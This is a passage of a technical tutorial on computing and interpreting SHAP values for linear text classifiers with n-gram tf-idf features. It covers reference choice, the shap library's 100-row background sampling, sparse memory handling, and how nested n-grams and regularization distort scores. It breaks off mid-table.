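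LIME's simplified inputs for word counts, by contrast, record which words are present. "Slow service" then has the simplified inputs (0, 0, 0), so missingness requires three scores of zero, and the zero reference gives them. Both methods satisfy missingness, so it is not an argument against giving an absent word a deviation score.

### Whether to show absent words

According to the SHAP notebook on film reviews, absent words are "often just as important" as present ones. The calculation with 20,000 terms showed that absent terms together contribute about as much as present ones, but a single absent term rarely contributes as much as a present one unless it is common or has a very large weight.

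The best reason to show absent terms is that some predictions can't be explained without them. The output for "slow service" is below average because the review lacks "good", and a list of its present terms would be blank. Without the absent terms, the scores also don't add up to the difference between the output and the average. For "good value", the one present term accounts for only +0.3 of a difference of +0.9.

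On the other hand, a reader can check a present word against the text but can't do much with a list of thousands of absent words. For this kind of data, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, use only present words in their explanations, which are small sets of words whose removal would change the predicted class. They acknowledge that absence can sometimes be significant evidence.

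Scores for absent words also contain little information about the particular document. "Not good" gets the same +0.4 in all eight reviews that lack it, which helps explain why these reviews differ from the average but not why they differ from each other.

A workable compromise is to list the present terms one by one and combine the absent ones into two totals, one positive and one negative. "Good value" would then have +0.3 for "good" and +0.6 for absent terms, and the sum would still be correct. An absent term with an unusually large score can have its own line.

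Recent papers are not always clear about which reference they use. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) train a linear support vector machine on IMDB reviews, using tf-idf values for runs of one to three words. They describe its SHAP values as the product of the tf-idf values and the coefficients. This product is the score against an empty document, and it omits the mean that the shap library subtracts when it has ordinary background data. To reproduce the scores, a reader needs to know which of the two they computed.

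Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, use SHAP on tf-idf unigrams and bigrams in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. They chose a linear model partly because, they say, each SHAP value can be linked to a term in the source text. This is true of nonzero scores when the reference is zero, but when the reference is the mean, most nonzero scores belong to terms that the text doesn't contain.

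*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) also multiplies tf-idf values by coefficients, but scores only the words present in each document and doesn't call the result SHAP. Patil tests whether a language model's explanations mention the words that are predictive in a linear classifier. On IMDB, with logistic regression, explanations of correct predictions mentioned about 28% of the top five supporting terms, compared with 21% for incorrect predictions. The zero reference suits this purpose because an explanation of a review would seldom mention words that the review doesn't contain.

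### Ranking terms across all documents

To summarize a whole model, people usually average the size of each feature's scores over many documents. This is the default order in SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, which draws one dot per document for each of the top features. For a presence feature we can work out the average exactly. If the term occurs in a fraction p of the documents, its score has size |w|(1 − p) in those documents and |w|p in the rest, so the mean absolute score is

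p × |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |w|p = 2|w|p(1 − p)

This is largest when the term occurs in half of the documents, and is roughly 2|w|p for a rare term. In the ten-document example, it is 0.24 for "not", 0.42 for "good" and 0.64 for "not good".

This formula ranks rare phrases low even when they decide the prediction. A phrase with a weight of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55 where it occurs, which is enough to decide most predictions. If it occurs in one document in a thousand, its mean absolute score is 0.008. A word with a weight of only 0.1 that occurs in 30% of documents scores 0.042 and ranks well above the phrase.

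If the features in the IMDB notebook recorded only presence, a term that appears in ten of the 20,000 reviews, the notebook's minimum, would need about 500 times the weight of a term found in half the reviews to rank equally. The idf factor offsets little of this difference, because before scaling it raises the rarer term's values only about fivefold relative to the common term's.

The feature ranking also depends on the reference, because changing the reference changes the mean absolute scores, even though it leaves the differences between documents' scores unchanged. Measured from zero, the mean absolute score of a presence feature is |w|p, which ranks "good" (0.7) above "not good" (0.4). Using the mean as the reference reverses that order. The two references agree on the ranking of rare terms, because the mean reference gives them almost exactly twice the mean absolute score that the zero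 reference does.

Ranking by weight alone has the opposite fault, because it ignores how often a feature occurs. In *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016) studied a linear model that predicted interest in a luxury retailer from several million features, each recording whether a user had visited a web address. They counted how many users the model would still correctly classify as interested if it kept only the top features on a list. The count was about half as high for lists ranked by weight as for lists that also took frequency into account, because many features with large weights hardly ever occurred. For example, ebay.com ranked 17th by weight but first on one of the lists that took frequency into account.

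Their test favors features that explain many cases, so it supports using the mean absolute score to summarize typical predictions, but not to search for rare phrases that could flip a prediction. For that search, SHAP's documentation suggests sorting by the maximum absolute score. For a rare presence feature this is |w|(1 − p), almost the full size of the weight, so the list will also include terms that got large weights by chance in a handful of documents. Printing the number of documents beside each term shows whether an entry rests on ten reviews or thousands.

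## Computing the scores on sparse data with the shap library

Once we have chosen a reference, computing the scores takes about ten lines of Python. The shap library's *LinearExplainer* applies the deviation formula directly, but it causes two problems with n-grams. If we give it a background matrix, it normally estimates the feature means from only 100 of the documents. It also returns a score for every term in the vocabulary, which can exhaust a computer's memory.

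### From raw text to scores

The example below is adapted from the film-review notebook in SHAP's documentation. It uses the same settings but adds bigrams, keeps the large matrix sparse and supplies the background differently.

```python
vec = TfidfVectorizer(ngram_range=(1, 2), min_df=10)
A = vec.fit_transform(train_texts)            # sparse matrix
clf = LogisticRegression(C=0.1).fit(A, train_labels)

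mu = np.asarray(A.mean(axis=0)).ravel()       # means over all rows
explainer = shap.LinearExplainer(clf, (mu, None))

B = vec.transform(new_texts[:50])
scores = explainer.shap_values(B.toarray())   # 50 rows, one column per term

gap = scores.sum(axis=1) + explainer.expected_value - clf.decision_function(B)
```

The vectorizer learns its vocabulary and idf factors from the training texts alone. Every other text, including any special comparison group, has to go through the same fitted vectorizer with `transform`. Calling `fit_transform` again builds a new vocabulary, so column 500 no longer holds the term that weight 500 belongs to. The number of columns usually changes too, which causes an error. But if `max_features` caps the vocabulary, both versions can have the same size, and then there is no error to reveal the mismatch.

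This code uses the whole training set as the background. To use a different comparison group, we would compute `mu` from that group's rows and leave the rest of the code unchanged.

We need to pass the explainer the classifier itself, not the scikit-learn pipeline that people often use to bundle it with the vectorizer. In an older copy of SHAP, the explainer's source code (*_linear.py*) gets the weights and intercept from the model's `coef_` and `intercept_` attributes, which a pipeline lacks. A linear support vector machine has both. For a model from another library, we can pass the weights and intercept as a pair.

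The last line of the code checks that the scores and the base value add up to the model's output. Every entry of `gap` should be zero apart from rounding error. A large gap often means that someone compared the sum with a probability from `predict_proba` instead of the log-odds from `decision_function`. It can also mean that the scores and the outputs come from different models or different versions of the document.

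This check can't detect a wrong mean. If the explainer uses some other vector m in place of the true means, it uses m for the base value as well, and m cancels:

Σ w_i (x_i − m_i) + ( b + Σ w_i m_i ) = b + Σ w_i x_i

It is also worth adding a line to check that the base value in `explainer.expected_value` equals the average of `clf.decision_function(A)` over all the background documents. The two normally differ when the explainer gets a large background matrix in the usual way.

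### The hidden sample of 100 documents

The notebook passes its full matrix of 20,000 training reviews to `shap.Explainer`, which picks a suitable method for the model. In the SHAP source code, this tool first wraps the matrix in a masker, an object that supplies values for the unknown features. `LinearExplainer` does the same when called directly. According to the SHAP reference page, this masker, `Independent`, takes a random sample from any background larger than its `max_samples` setting, which defaults to 100. SHAP therefore computes the notebook's feature means from 100 reviews, or 0.5% of those supplied.

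The limit makes sense for other kinds of model. A method that treats the model as a black box has to run it repeatedly on every background row, so more rows take longer. The scores for a linear model need only the background mean, which takes one pass over the data to compute, even with millions of rows.

A sample of 100 documents is much too small for sparse text. If a term occurs in a fraction p of the documents, the probability that none of 100 independent draws contains it is (1 − p)^100.

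| Documents containing the term | Chance that 100 rows miss it | Chance that 1,000 rows miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.05% (10 of 20,000) | 0.95 | 0.61 |

If a term doesn't appear in the sample, the explainer takes its mean to be zero, and the term scores zero in every document that lacks it. If a term that occurs in 0.1% of documents appears in one of 100 sampled rows, the explainer overestimates the mean of its presence feature tenfold, as 0.01 instead of 0.001.

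The effect of sampling the mean depends on the term. A rare presence feature with a true mean of 0.001 should score 0.999w where it occurs. If the sampled mean is 0 or 0.01, it scores w or 0.99w instead, an error of at most 1%. Where the feature is absent, it should score −0.001w but scores 0 or −0.01w, which is a large relative error in a tiny score.

The absolute error is larger for common words. Suppose "good" occurs in 70% of a large collection of reviews and has a weight of 1. Its score in a review that contains it should be +0.30, but its mean in a sample of 100 reviews is typically off by about 0.05, which shifts the score by the same amount.

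The errors also add up across the vocabulary. The base value becomes the average output of the 100 sampled documents, and its typical error is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √100. That is 0.15 if the log-odds of the background documents have a standard deviation of 1.5. The sum of each document's scores is then off by the same amount in the opposite direction.

On the question-and-answer page *SHAP values for linear model different from those calculated manually*, a programmer describes this problem with a five-feature model of house prices. The programmer computed w(x − mean) by hand for one case. The score for housing age was −0.460 by hand and −0.472 from the library. For average occupancy, the scores were −0.0020 and −0.0025, a difference of about a quarter.

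Another user traced the discrepancy to the masker and showed that using the explainer's stored means, in `explainer.mean`, reproduces the library's scores. They also suggested supplying fewer than 100 rows. This makes the hand calculation and the library agree, but only because both then use the same poor estimate of the means.

Running the explainer again doesn't reveal the problem. The library's sampling function has a fixed random seed by default, `random_state=0` in the SHAP reference, so it picks the same rows from the same matrix every time. Identical results from two runs therefore don't show that 100 rows were enough. (Tests of stability have to vary the background deliberately.)

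There are two ways to get the correct means:

- Raise the limit by passing `shap.maskers.Independent(A, max_samples=A.shape[0])` as the background, which keeps every row.
- Compute the means ourselves and pass them in, as in the code above.

SHAP's page on *LinearExplainer* documents the second option, listing a pair of mean and covariance among the backgrounds it accepts. The covariance records how each pair of features varies together. For 16,416 features it would take up 2.2 GB, but the interventional calculation in the older source code never uses it, so `None` can be passed instead. The code may have changed since then, so it is prudent to compare `explainer.mean` with `mu` once after installing a new version.

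The developers have argued about how prominently to report the sampling. CloseChoice (2024), in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, proposed a warning that would tell users how to set a higher limit, for example 1,000 rows. The table shows that 1,000 rows is still too few for n-grams. A reviewer replied that the sampling probably happens in most runs, so a visible warning each time would be excessive, and preferred a message at the lower INFO level. CloseChoice thought it was bad practice to change user-supplied data without at least an INFO message, and would have preferred that users set the limit themselves.

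According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released on May 28, logs an INFO message when it samples the background data. Python doesn't display INFO messages unless the user turns them on, for example with `logging.basicConfig(level=logging.INFO)`, so many people will still not know that SHAP is using only a sample of their background data.

### Why the scores fill the memory

If each of 5,000 reviews contains 150 distinct terms, their sparse tf-idf matrix has 750,000 non-zero values. At 12 bytes each (eight for the value and four for the column number), they take up about 9 MB.

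Subtracting the means removes this advantage. A cell that held 0 now holds −μ_i, which is non-zero for every term that occurs in the background, so the software has to store every cell. The h1ros blog post *Sentiment Analysis by SHAP with Logistic Regression* reruns the IMDB example with a vocabulary of 16,416 words. Scoring 5,000 reviews then produces 82 million numbers, which take up 0.66 GB at eight bytes each. With 500,000 n-grams, which is not unusual once bigrams and trigrams are included, the same reviews need 20 GB.

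The current notebook uses even more memory because it converts the training and test matrices to dense form before training the model. With 16,416 features, the training matrix alone takes 2.6 GB. According to a comment in the code, sparse input also works, but the library can't yet select rows from the resulting explanation object, as the plots require. An older version of the SHAP notebook passed sparse matrices to the explainer and converted only the test matrix to dense form, for plotting. This reduces the memory needed for the input, but the scores are still dense.

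Most of these numbers are repeats, because a term absent from a review always scores −w_i μ_i, and the full matrix stores that value again for every review without the term. The blog post by h1ros shows the scores of the first and last three terms for the first and last three reviews. None of these reviews contains any of these terms, so all six rows are identical, starting with 0.0000061, 0.0000853 and −0.0000021.

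We can avoid this by multiplying out the score:

w_i (x_i − μ_i) = w_i x_i − w_i μ_i

The first product is zero wherever the term is absent, so it fits in a sparse matrix. The second doesn't depend on the document, so one vector holds it for the entire collection. In code:

```python
w = clf.coef_[0]
P = B.multiply(w).tocsr()    # sparse: weight times value
c = w * mu                   # one number per term
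```

The score of term i in document d is `P[d, i] - c[i]`. With 500,000 n-grams, `c` takes up 4 MB, and `P` is about as small as the original tf-idf matrix. This calculation is exact and doesn't need the shap library.

In the ten-document example, c is (−0.2, 0.7, −0.4), which sums to 0.1. The row of P for "good value" is (0, 1, 0), and subtracting c gives the same scores as before, +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4. We can get the combined score of the absent terms without listing them by subtracting the present term's entry from the sum of c and changing the sign, which gives −(0.1 − 0.7) = +0.6. Doing this separately for the positive and negative entries of c gives the two totals for absent terms that a compact explanation needs, and the amount of computation depends only on the number of terms in the document.

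Rankings over many documents don't require the dense matrix either. Suppose we want the mean absolute score of term i over N documents, n_i of which contain it. Each of the other N − n_i documents contributes |w_i| μ_i, so

mean |φ_i| = |w_i| × [ Σ |x_i − μ_i| + (N − n_i) μ_i ] / N

where the sum runs only over the documents that contain the term. For "good" this gives (7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7)/10 = 0.42, the same as before.

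None of this is necessary for a handful of documents. One dense row of 500,000 scores takes up only 4 MB, so it is simplest to convert just the documents we want to plot, as the first block of code does with 50. A larger job can also run in batches, as long as every batch uses the same `mu`, since computing a new mean for each batch would change the reference.

Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.mimic.models.linear_model module* includes a variant of *LinearExplainer* that it describes as supporting sparse data and sparse output. It helps to check how a tool handles the means before relying on such output. Exact deviation scores against a full background have few zeros, so storing them in a sparse format saves no memory. If a tool's output is mostly zeros, either most of its means are zero, as they are with a sample of 100 rows, or it leaves out the scores of absent terms.

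The library's correlation-aware mode is not available here, because it refuses sparse input.

### Units, classes and signs

For a logistic regression, *LinearExplainer* returns scores in log-odds. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, an example with a neural network, converts the model's probabilities into log-odds so that the scores add up properly. A linear model doesn't need this step because the explainer uses the weights and never computes a probability.

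Readers often want probabilities. We can convert the base value and the output with the logistic function, but not the individual scores, since a term with a score of zero would get a probability of 0.5. A single score instead tells us how much a term multiplies the odds. In the review "not good", the bigram's score of −1.6 multiplies the odds of a positive review by e^(−1.6), or about 0.20.

With two classes, a positive score counts toward the second class in the model's `classes_` attribute. scikit-learn sorts the labels, so False comes before True and "ham" before "spam". In a fake-news detector with the labels "fake" and "real", a positive score therefore counts toward "real", even though the detector is meant to find fakes.

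It is easy to get the direction of the scores wrong, as both the film-review notebook and its older version do. A quick check is the weight of a clearly favorable word, such as "excellent". If the weight is positive, positive scores favor good reviews. The word's score is less suitable because it has the opposite sign in reviews that lack the word.

A model with three or more classes has a separate set of weights, and therefore a separate set of scores, for each class. The library returns the scores as a three-dimensional array indexed by document, feature and class. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of classes, so the 0.66 GB of the IMDB example would become 13 GB with 20 classes.

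Old code can index this array incorrectly without raising an error. Before version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, the library returned a list with one matrix per class, so `scores[1]` held all the scores for the second class. Now `scores[1]` holds the second document's scores for every class, and `scores[:, :, 1]` holds the scores for the second class. Version 0.45.0 also removed the `feature_dependence` argument, which the blog post and the older notebook use, so their code no longer runs as written.

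Scores for several classes also need more careful reading, because a term can have a positive score for a class and still make that class less likely. Logistic regression usually handles several classes with the softmax function, which makes each class's probability proportional to e^z, where z is that class's weighted sum. If three classes A, B and C all start with z = 0, each has a probability of 0.33. A term with scores of 1, 2 and −3 changes the probabilities to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.005. Class A becomes less likely because the term raises B's weighted sum by more than A's.

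The difference between two classes' scores is easier to interpret. Under softmax, ln(p_A / p_B) = z_A − z_B, so the term contributes 1 − 2 = −1 to the log-odds of A against B. To explain why the model chose one class over another, we can subtract the other class's scores from the chosen class's scores and rank the terms by the result.

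## How n-gram features depend on one another

A deviation score depends only on its own feature. (Conditional scores lose this property when features are correlated, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows for linear models with normally distributed inputs.) But the n-grams in a document come from the same words, so their values can't vary separately. This affects both what a score means and which weights the model learns.

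### Nesting and overlap

A bigram can't occur without its words, so a document's count of "not good" can't exceed its count of "not" or its count of "good". Miratrix and Ackerman (2015), in *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora*, use this in a program that searches for informative phrases of any length. In any document, a longer phrase occurs at most as often as the shorter phrase it begins with, so the program can sometimes rule out every continuation of a phrase at once.

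Most features in an n-gram model are phrases. In Miratrix and Ackerman's collection of 49,558 workplace accident reports, 8,698 single words, 81,863 two-word phrases and 122,528 three-word phrases occur at least five times, so phrases make up 96% of the features.

Nesting is lopsided. In the ten-document example, "not" has a mean of 0.4, but it is certain to occur in a review that contains "not good". In the eight reviews without "not good", its mean falls only to 0.25. The correlation between the two features is 0.61. For presence features in general, if a word occurs in a fraction p_w of the documents and a phrase containing it in a fraction p_b, their correlation is

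r = √( p_b (1 − p_w) / ( p_w (1 − p_b) ) )

If "not" occurs in half of all reviews and "not good" in 1%, the correlation between the two features is only 0.10. Most correlation checks would not flag this pair, even though every review that contains "not good" also contains "not".

Phrases also overlap with each other. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), which applies n-grams to test-takers' actions, defines n-grams with a sliding window. A sequence of T items contains T − n + 1 runs of length n, so a 100-word review contains 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 runs of one to three words.

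In "the food was not good at all", the word "not" belongs to six features of one to three words: "not", "was not", "not good", "food was not", "was not good" and "not good at". If the features are runs of three to five characters, one character can belong to 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 of them. Some classifiers combine the two types, such as the detector of condescending language in *SATLab at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022), which uses only character and word n-grams as features.

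Even in Zia and Malik's classifier, which uses only unigrams and bigrams, a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to three terms, each with its own score.

Overlap can make features either more or less likely to occur together. "Was not" and "not good" both contain "not", so each makes the other more likely. One "not" can't start both "not good" and "not bad", so each occurrence of one leaves one fewer "not" for the other. Every "not" starts exactly one bigram unless it is the last word of the text, so the count of "not" equals the total count of bigrams that start with it, plus one if the text ends with it. A minimum document frequency breaks this equality by removing rare bigrams, but the count of "not" remains largely predictable from the bigrams that are left.

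### Topics, fixed phrases and scaling

Words can depend on each other without sharing any text. Miratrix and Ackerman's summary of accident reports about the solvent methylene chloride included both "bathtub" and "stripper", because workers had died while refinishing bathtubs.

A shared topic is enough to make two words dependent. Suppose half of a collection consists of hotel reviews, of which 60% contain "room" and 40% contain "breakfast", while each word appears in 2% of the other reviews, and the two words are independent within each half. "Room" then occurs in 31% of all reviews but in 57% of those that contain "breakfast". Using only hotel reviews as the background removes this dependence. Dependence from nesting is harder to remove, because any review that contains "not good" also contains "not", whatever its topic.

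Fixed phrases are the extreme case. If "hong" and "kong" occur only in "Hong Kong", then "hong", "kong" and "hong kong" have identical columns.

Huge numbers of character n-grams have identical columns. Zhang and Lee (2006), in *Extracting Key-Substring-Group Features for Text Classification*, grouped character strings of every length so that all the strings in a group have the same count in any given document. Their collection of Reuters news stories has about 4.5 million characters and more than 9 trillion substrings, but the substrings that occur more than once form fewer than 4.5 million groups. A statistical model can't distinguish between the members of a group because their columns are identical.

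Scaling each document to length 1 also makes its terms' values depend on each other. The tf-idf values of "not", "good" and "not good" in the review "not good" were 0.559, 0.412 and 0.719. In "not good food, good service", with the same three-term vocabulary, "good" occurs twice and its value rises to 0.671. The other two values fall to 0.455 and 0.585, although their counts are unchanged. The effect is weaker in longer documents. If a review has 100 terms with equal values, adding another such term lowers each value by about 0.5%.

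### Vectors that no text can have

As the derivation showed, interventional SHAP can put "not good" into a review that lacks "not". Suppose we hold "not good" at 1 and take "not" and "good" from each of the ten background reviews in turn. The four "good value" reviews give (0, 1, 1), "not cheap" gives (1, 0, 1), and the two "slow service" reviews give (0, 0, 1). These seven of the ten vectors are impossible because each lacks at least one of the bigram's words.

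The number of impossible vectors depends on which features we hold fixed:

| Features held at 1 | Impossible vectors out of ten |
|---|---|
| not good | 7 |
| good, not good | 6 |
| not, not good | 3 |
| any other group | 0 |

Across the eight groups, 16 of the 80 vectors are impossible, and all 16 arise when we fix the bigram and leave out one or both of its words.

When tf-idf vectors are scaled to unit length, almost every mixture of values from two texts is impossible. For example, keeping "not" at 0.559 and taking the other values from "good value" gives (0.559, 1, 0). A text can contain "not" and "good" without the bigram "not good", but no text can produce this vector because its length is 1.15 instead of 1.

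*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) fills in missing words instead of missing n-gram features. In one example, the opening "most new movies have" gets its ending from another review and becomes "most new movies have an extraordinary bore". That is odd English, but someone could write it. Filling in n-gram features separately can produce a vector that no text could have, such as one where "not good" is present and "not" is absent.

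### The extrapolation objection

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that such inputs make the scores unreliable, because the training data contains nothing like them and the explanation therefore depends on how the model extrapolates.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how someone could exploit this with a model that bases its decisions about real people solely on race but behaves differently on unrealistic combinations of features. The model's interventional scores for race could then be zero.

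A linear model applies the same weights to realistic and unrealistic inputs. Its output for the impossible vector (0, 1, 1) is 1 − 2 = −1, and the same two weights help produce its outputs for "good value" and "not good". Changing the weight of "good" to alter the output for impossible vectors would also change the outputs for real reviews that contain the word.

*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) studies extrapolation in a linear spline, a function made of straight segments with different slopes. In such a model, a mixed input can fall on a segment whose slope the real data barely determines, whereas a purely linear model has only one slope per feature.

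Lu also argues that random filling misleads even for a linear model. Lu's example is the sum of two binary features that are always equal, with scores x_1 − 1/2 and x_2 − 1/2. Lu treats these scores as unequal, but they are equal for every input that can occur, as they should be, because x_1 always equals x_2 in that data.

Chen and colleagues defend interventional scores as "true to the model" and tested them on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This had to happen, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model lowers the output by exactly its interventional score.

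The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies the same assumption behind interventional scores in general.

The independence assumption often fails for n-grams. Deleting "not" from "not good" also deletes the bigram, and the output rises from −1.5 to 1. The weight of "not" accounts for only 0.5 of this 2.5 rise. The score for "not" describes the effect of changing that word while the bigram "not good" stays in place, which no edit to the text can do. A writer can remove the bigram and keep both words by writing "not very good", but in a full vocabulary this edit also adds "very", "not very" and "very good".

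The problem also arises outside text. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) applies SHAP to a classifier of particle jets in which one measured quantity tends to fall as the number of particles rises. The SHAP values describe what happens when that quantity varies and the particle count can take any value.

The defense of linear models is also incomplete. If "hong", "kong" and "hong kong" always occur together, a model that gives them weights of 1.5, 0 and 0 produces the same output for every document as a model that gives them weights of 0.5 each. The models' outputs differ only on vectors that contain some of the three terms but not all, yet the models assign the terms different deviation scores. Both sets of weights fit the data equally well, so the penalty used in training determines which set is learned.

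### How penalties divide a weight

If the three identical columns need a combined weight of 1.5, the L2 penalty is 1.5² = 2.25 when one column has all the weight and 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 when each column has a weight of 0.5. The equal split has the smallest penalty, so training with an L2 penalty always produces it. Because splitting the weight lowers the penalty, the phrase also tends to get a larger combined weight than it would with a single column.

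The L1 penalty is 1.5 for every split without negative weights, so the model may keep only one of the three terms, whichever it is, or some mixture of them. The solution the software returns can depend on details such as the order of the columns.

The penalty can therefore decide whether a phrase appears near the top of an explanation. Suppose "Hong Kong" occurs in 2% of the documents and the features record presence. Where it occurs, the scores are:

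| Term | After an equal L2 split | If L1 keeps "hong kong" |
|---|---|---|
| hong | 0.49 | 0 |
| kong | 0.49 | 0 |
| hong kong | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| Total | 1.47 | 1.47 |

An unrelated word with a weight of 0.6 and the same frequency scores 0.588. If L2 regularization splits the phrase's weight across its three terms, the unrelated word ranks above each of them, even though the whole phrase changes the output 2.5 times as much as that word does. We can recover the phrase's effect by adding the three scores.

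Character n-grams split the credit among even more features. With the spaces around it, "excellent" contains 24 different runs of three to five characters. The split isn't equal, because some runs, such as "ent", also occur in many other words. Still, no single run's score is likely to reflect the importance of the word.

Spreading the weight helps when the goal is to find every feature related to an outcome. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They ranked the genes by interventional scores from two linear models, one with an L1 penalty and one with an elastic net penalty, which combines L1 and L2. The elastic net ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because the L1 model tends to pick only some genes from each correlated group. Someone searching a text classifier for all the terms associated with spam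 has a similar reason to avoid a pure L1 penalty.

Predictive accuracy is little help in choosing between such models. Zhang and Lee removed a substring if a single longer one accounted for more than a set share of its occurrences. Lowering that share from 100% to 40% cut the number of features that could appear in an explanation from 6,397 to 3,628. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed about the same, at 93.8% before and 94.1% after.

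### Opposite signs on nested features

Nested features often get weights with opposite signs, because a phrase's weight corrects what its words already contribute. In the ten-document example, "not" and "good" together contribute −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The bigram's weight must be −2 to bring the output for "not good" down to −1.5. An explanation of that review then lists "good" at +0.30, although the reviewer didn't praise anything.

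A phrase can even have a negative weight when most reviews that use it are positive. Suppose "great" has a weight of 2 and "pretty" a weight of 0, but a review with "pretty great" has only a 0.62 probability of being positive (log-odds of 0.5). With no other terms and an intercept of 0, "pretty great" must have a weight of −1.5 to lower the total from 2 to 0.5. A reader who sees that weight could easily mistake the phrase for criticism.

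Miratrix and Ackerman warn that a negative weight may only offset the positive weight of a correlated feature, and that both features may be more common in the positive class. They suggest allowing only positive weights when the aim is to summarize what distinguishes one group of documents. This makes the list of features easier to read, but it would prevent a sentiment classifier from giving "not good" a negative weight to offset the positive weight of "good".

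Opposite signs can also come from very little data. Suppose "hong" occurs in 50 documents, "hong kong" occurs in 49 of them, and "kong" is not in the vocabulary. The scores of those 49 documents depend only on the sum of the two weights. If that sum should be 1, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, or −3 and 4. Only the penalty and the remaining document, perhaps about a person named Hong, determine which solution is chosen. The L2 penalty is 0.5 for the first and 25 for the second, so a strong penalty keeps the weights close together, while a weak one can let a single document determine their signs.

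Splitting a phrase's weight across overlapping n-grams makes an important phrase look minor in a ranking. Two large weights that cancel can put both terms near the top even though their combined effect is small.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive score and the other a negative one. The paper recommends checking the correlations among the 25 top-ranked features and removing the lower-ranked feature in each highly correlated pair, unless that feature is in the top ten. This check would miss many nested n-gram pairs, such as "not" and "not good", whose correlation is 0.10. Removing the bigram would also make the classifier worse at telling "good" from "not good".

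### Redundancy and synergy in malware detection

Malware detectors also take many features from a single object. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, studied detectors that classify Windows program files by groups of features such as byte frequencies, text strings, headers and imported functions. They distinguish redundancy, where two groups carry the same information about the label, from synergy, where the groups are informative only together.

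In two datasets, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the average absolute correlation between feature groups showed that byte frequencies, strings and byte entropy (a measure of how random the bytes are) formed a redundant cluster. In a third dataset, EMBER-2024, the measure was interaction information, which is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were between structural groups such as headers and imports. Because the measures differed between datasets, these results don't show that redundancy dominates in some datasets and synergy in others.

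Words can be redundant, like "hong" and "kong", or synergistic, like "not" and "good", since the pair can reverse the meaning of "good". A linear model can't use this synergy with only a separate column for each word, because it just adds up their contributions. Using it requires a third column for the bigram "not good", which is nested with the other two because the bigram can't occur without both words.

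Interventional SHAP can produce impossible inputs only when features depend on one another. Mohseni and colleagues argue that synergy undermines the method, because filling in one group at random produces files that couldn't exist, but synergy can also occur between independent features. Suppose a label is 1 exactly when two independent coin tosses differ. Neither toss predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it, and filling in one toss at random never creates an impossible pair. When features are dependent, the study proves that mixed inputs have a different distribution from real ones. That could merely mean that rare combinations become more common, but for n-grams, nesting makes some mixed inputs impossible.

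The study's other experiment added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. Adding one copy of each of 20 features cut the originals' total credit from 4.08 to 2.06 in a detector built with LightGBM, a program that trains many decision trees. As the number of copies per feature group rose to 100, the loss settled between 40% and 50%. With XGBoost, a similar program, the results were erratic, with some groups losing more than 80% of their credit and others gaining.

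Mohseni and colleagues present this as a failure of the explanation and not of the detector, which they describe as fixed. They had proved that conditional SHAP gives each of m identical features 1/m of the credit, even if the model uses only one of them. But they attribute the erratic XGBoost results to how the program chooses between identical features when it builds its trees during training. So at least some of the credit seems to have moved because the trained models used the copies.

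These two effects are easy to separate in a linear text classifier. If we add a copy of a column to a trained model without retraining, the copy has a weight of zero and no deviation score changes. If we retrain with an L2 penalty, the original and its copies share the weight equally. The researchers suggest that LightGBM makes little use of additional copies, which would explain why the loss stayed near one half. An L2-penalized model would use all of them, so with 100 copies of a term, the original would keep 1/101 of the combined weight.

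## Taking correlations into account

Conditional SHAP accounts for correlations between terms by averaging only over documents that match the feature values we already know. We can do this by counting when there are three features and ten documents, but for a real vocabulary we need a statistical model of how terms occur together. The model in the shap library doesn't suit n-grams.

### The conditional scores of "not good"

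To find v for a set of known features, we keep the reviews that match "not good" on those features and average their outputs.

| Known features | Matching reviews | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| not | 4 | −0.75 | −0.2 |
| good | 7 | 0.214 | 0.4 |
| not good | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| not, good | 3 | −0.833 | 0.1 |
| not, not good | 2 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| good, not good | 2 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
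| all three | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Once we know that the bigram is present, only the two reviews that read "not good" remain, so v is −1.5 whatever else we know.

Each score is an average over the six possible orders. "Not" comes first in two orders and adds −0.85 each time. In one order, it follows only "good" and adds −0.833 − 0.214 = −1.048. In the other three, it comes after the bigram and adds nothing. The average is −0.458, compared with a deviation score of −0.30. The same calculation gives +0.024 for "good" instead of +0.30, and −1.166 for "not good" instead of −1.60.

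We can trace these differences by taking each weight separately. For a model that contains only the term −2 × "not good", the conditional Shapley values divide the bigram's deviation score of −1.60 among the features. Repeating this for the other two weights gives the table below (rounded), in which each column adds up to a deviation score and each row to a conditional score.

| Credit given to | From the weight of "not" | From the weight of "good" | From the weight of "not good" | Conditional score |
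|---|---|---|---|---|
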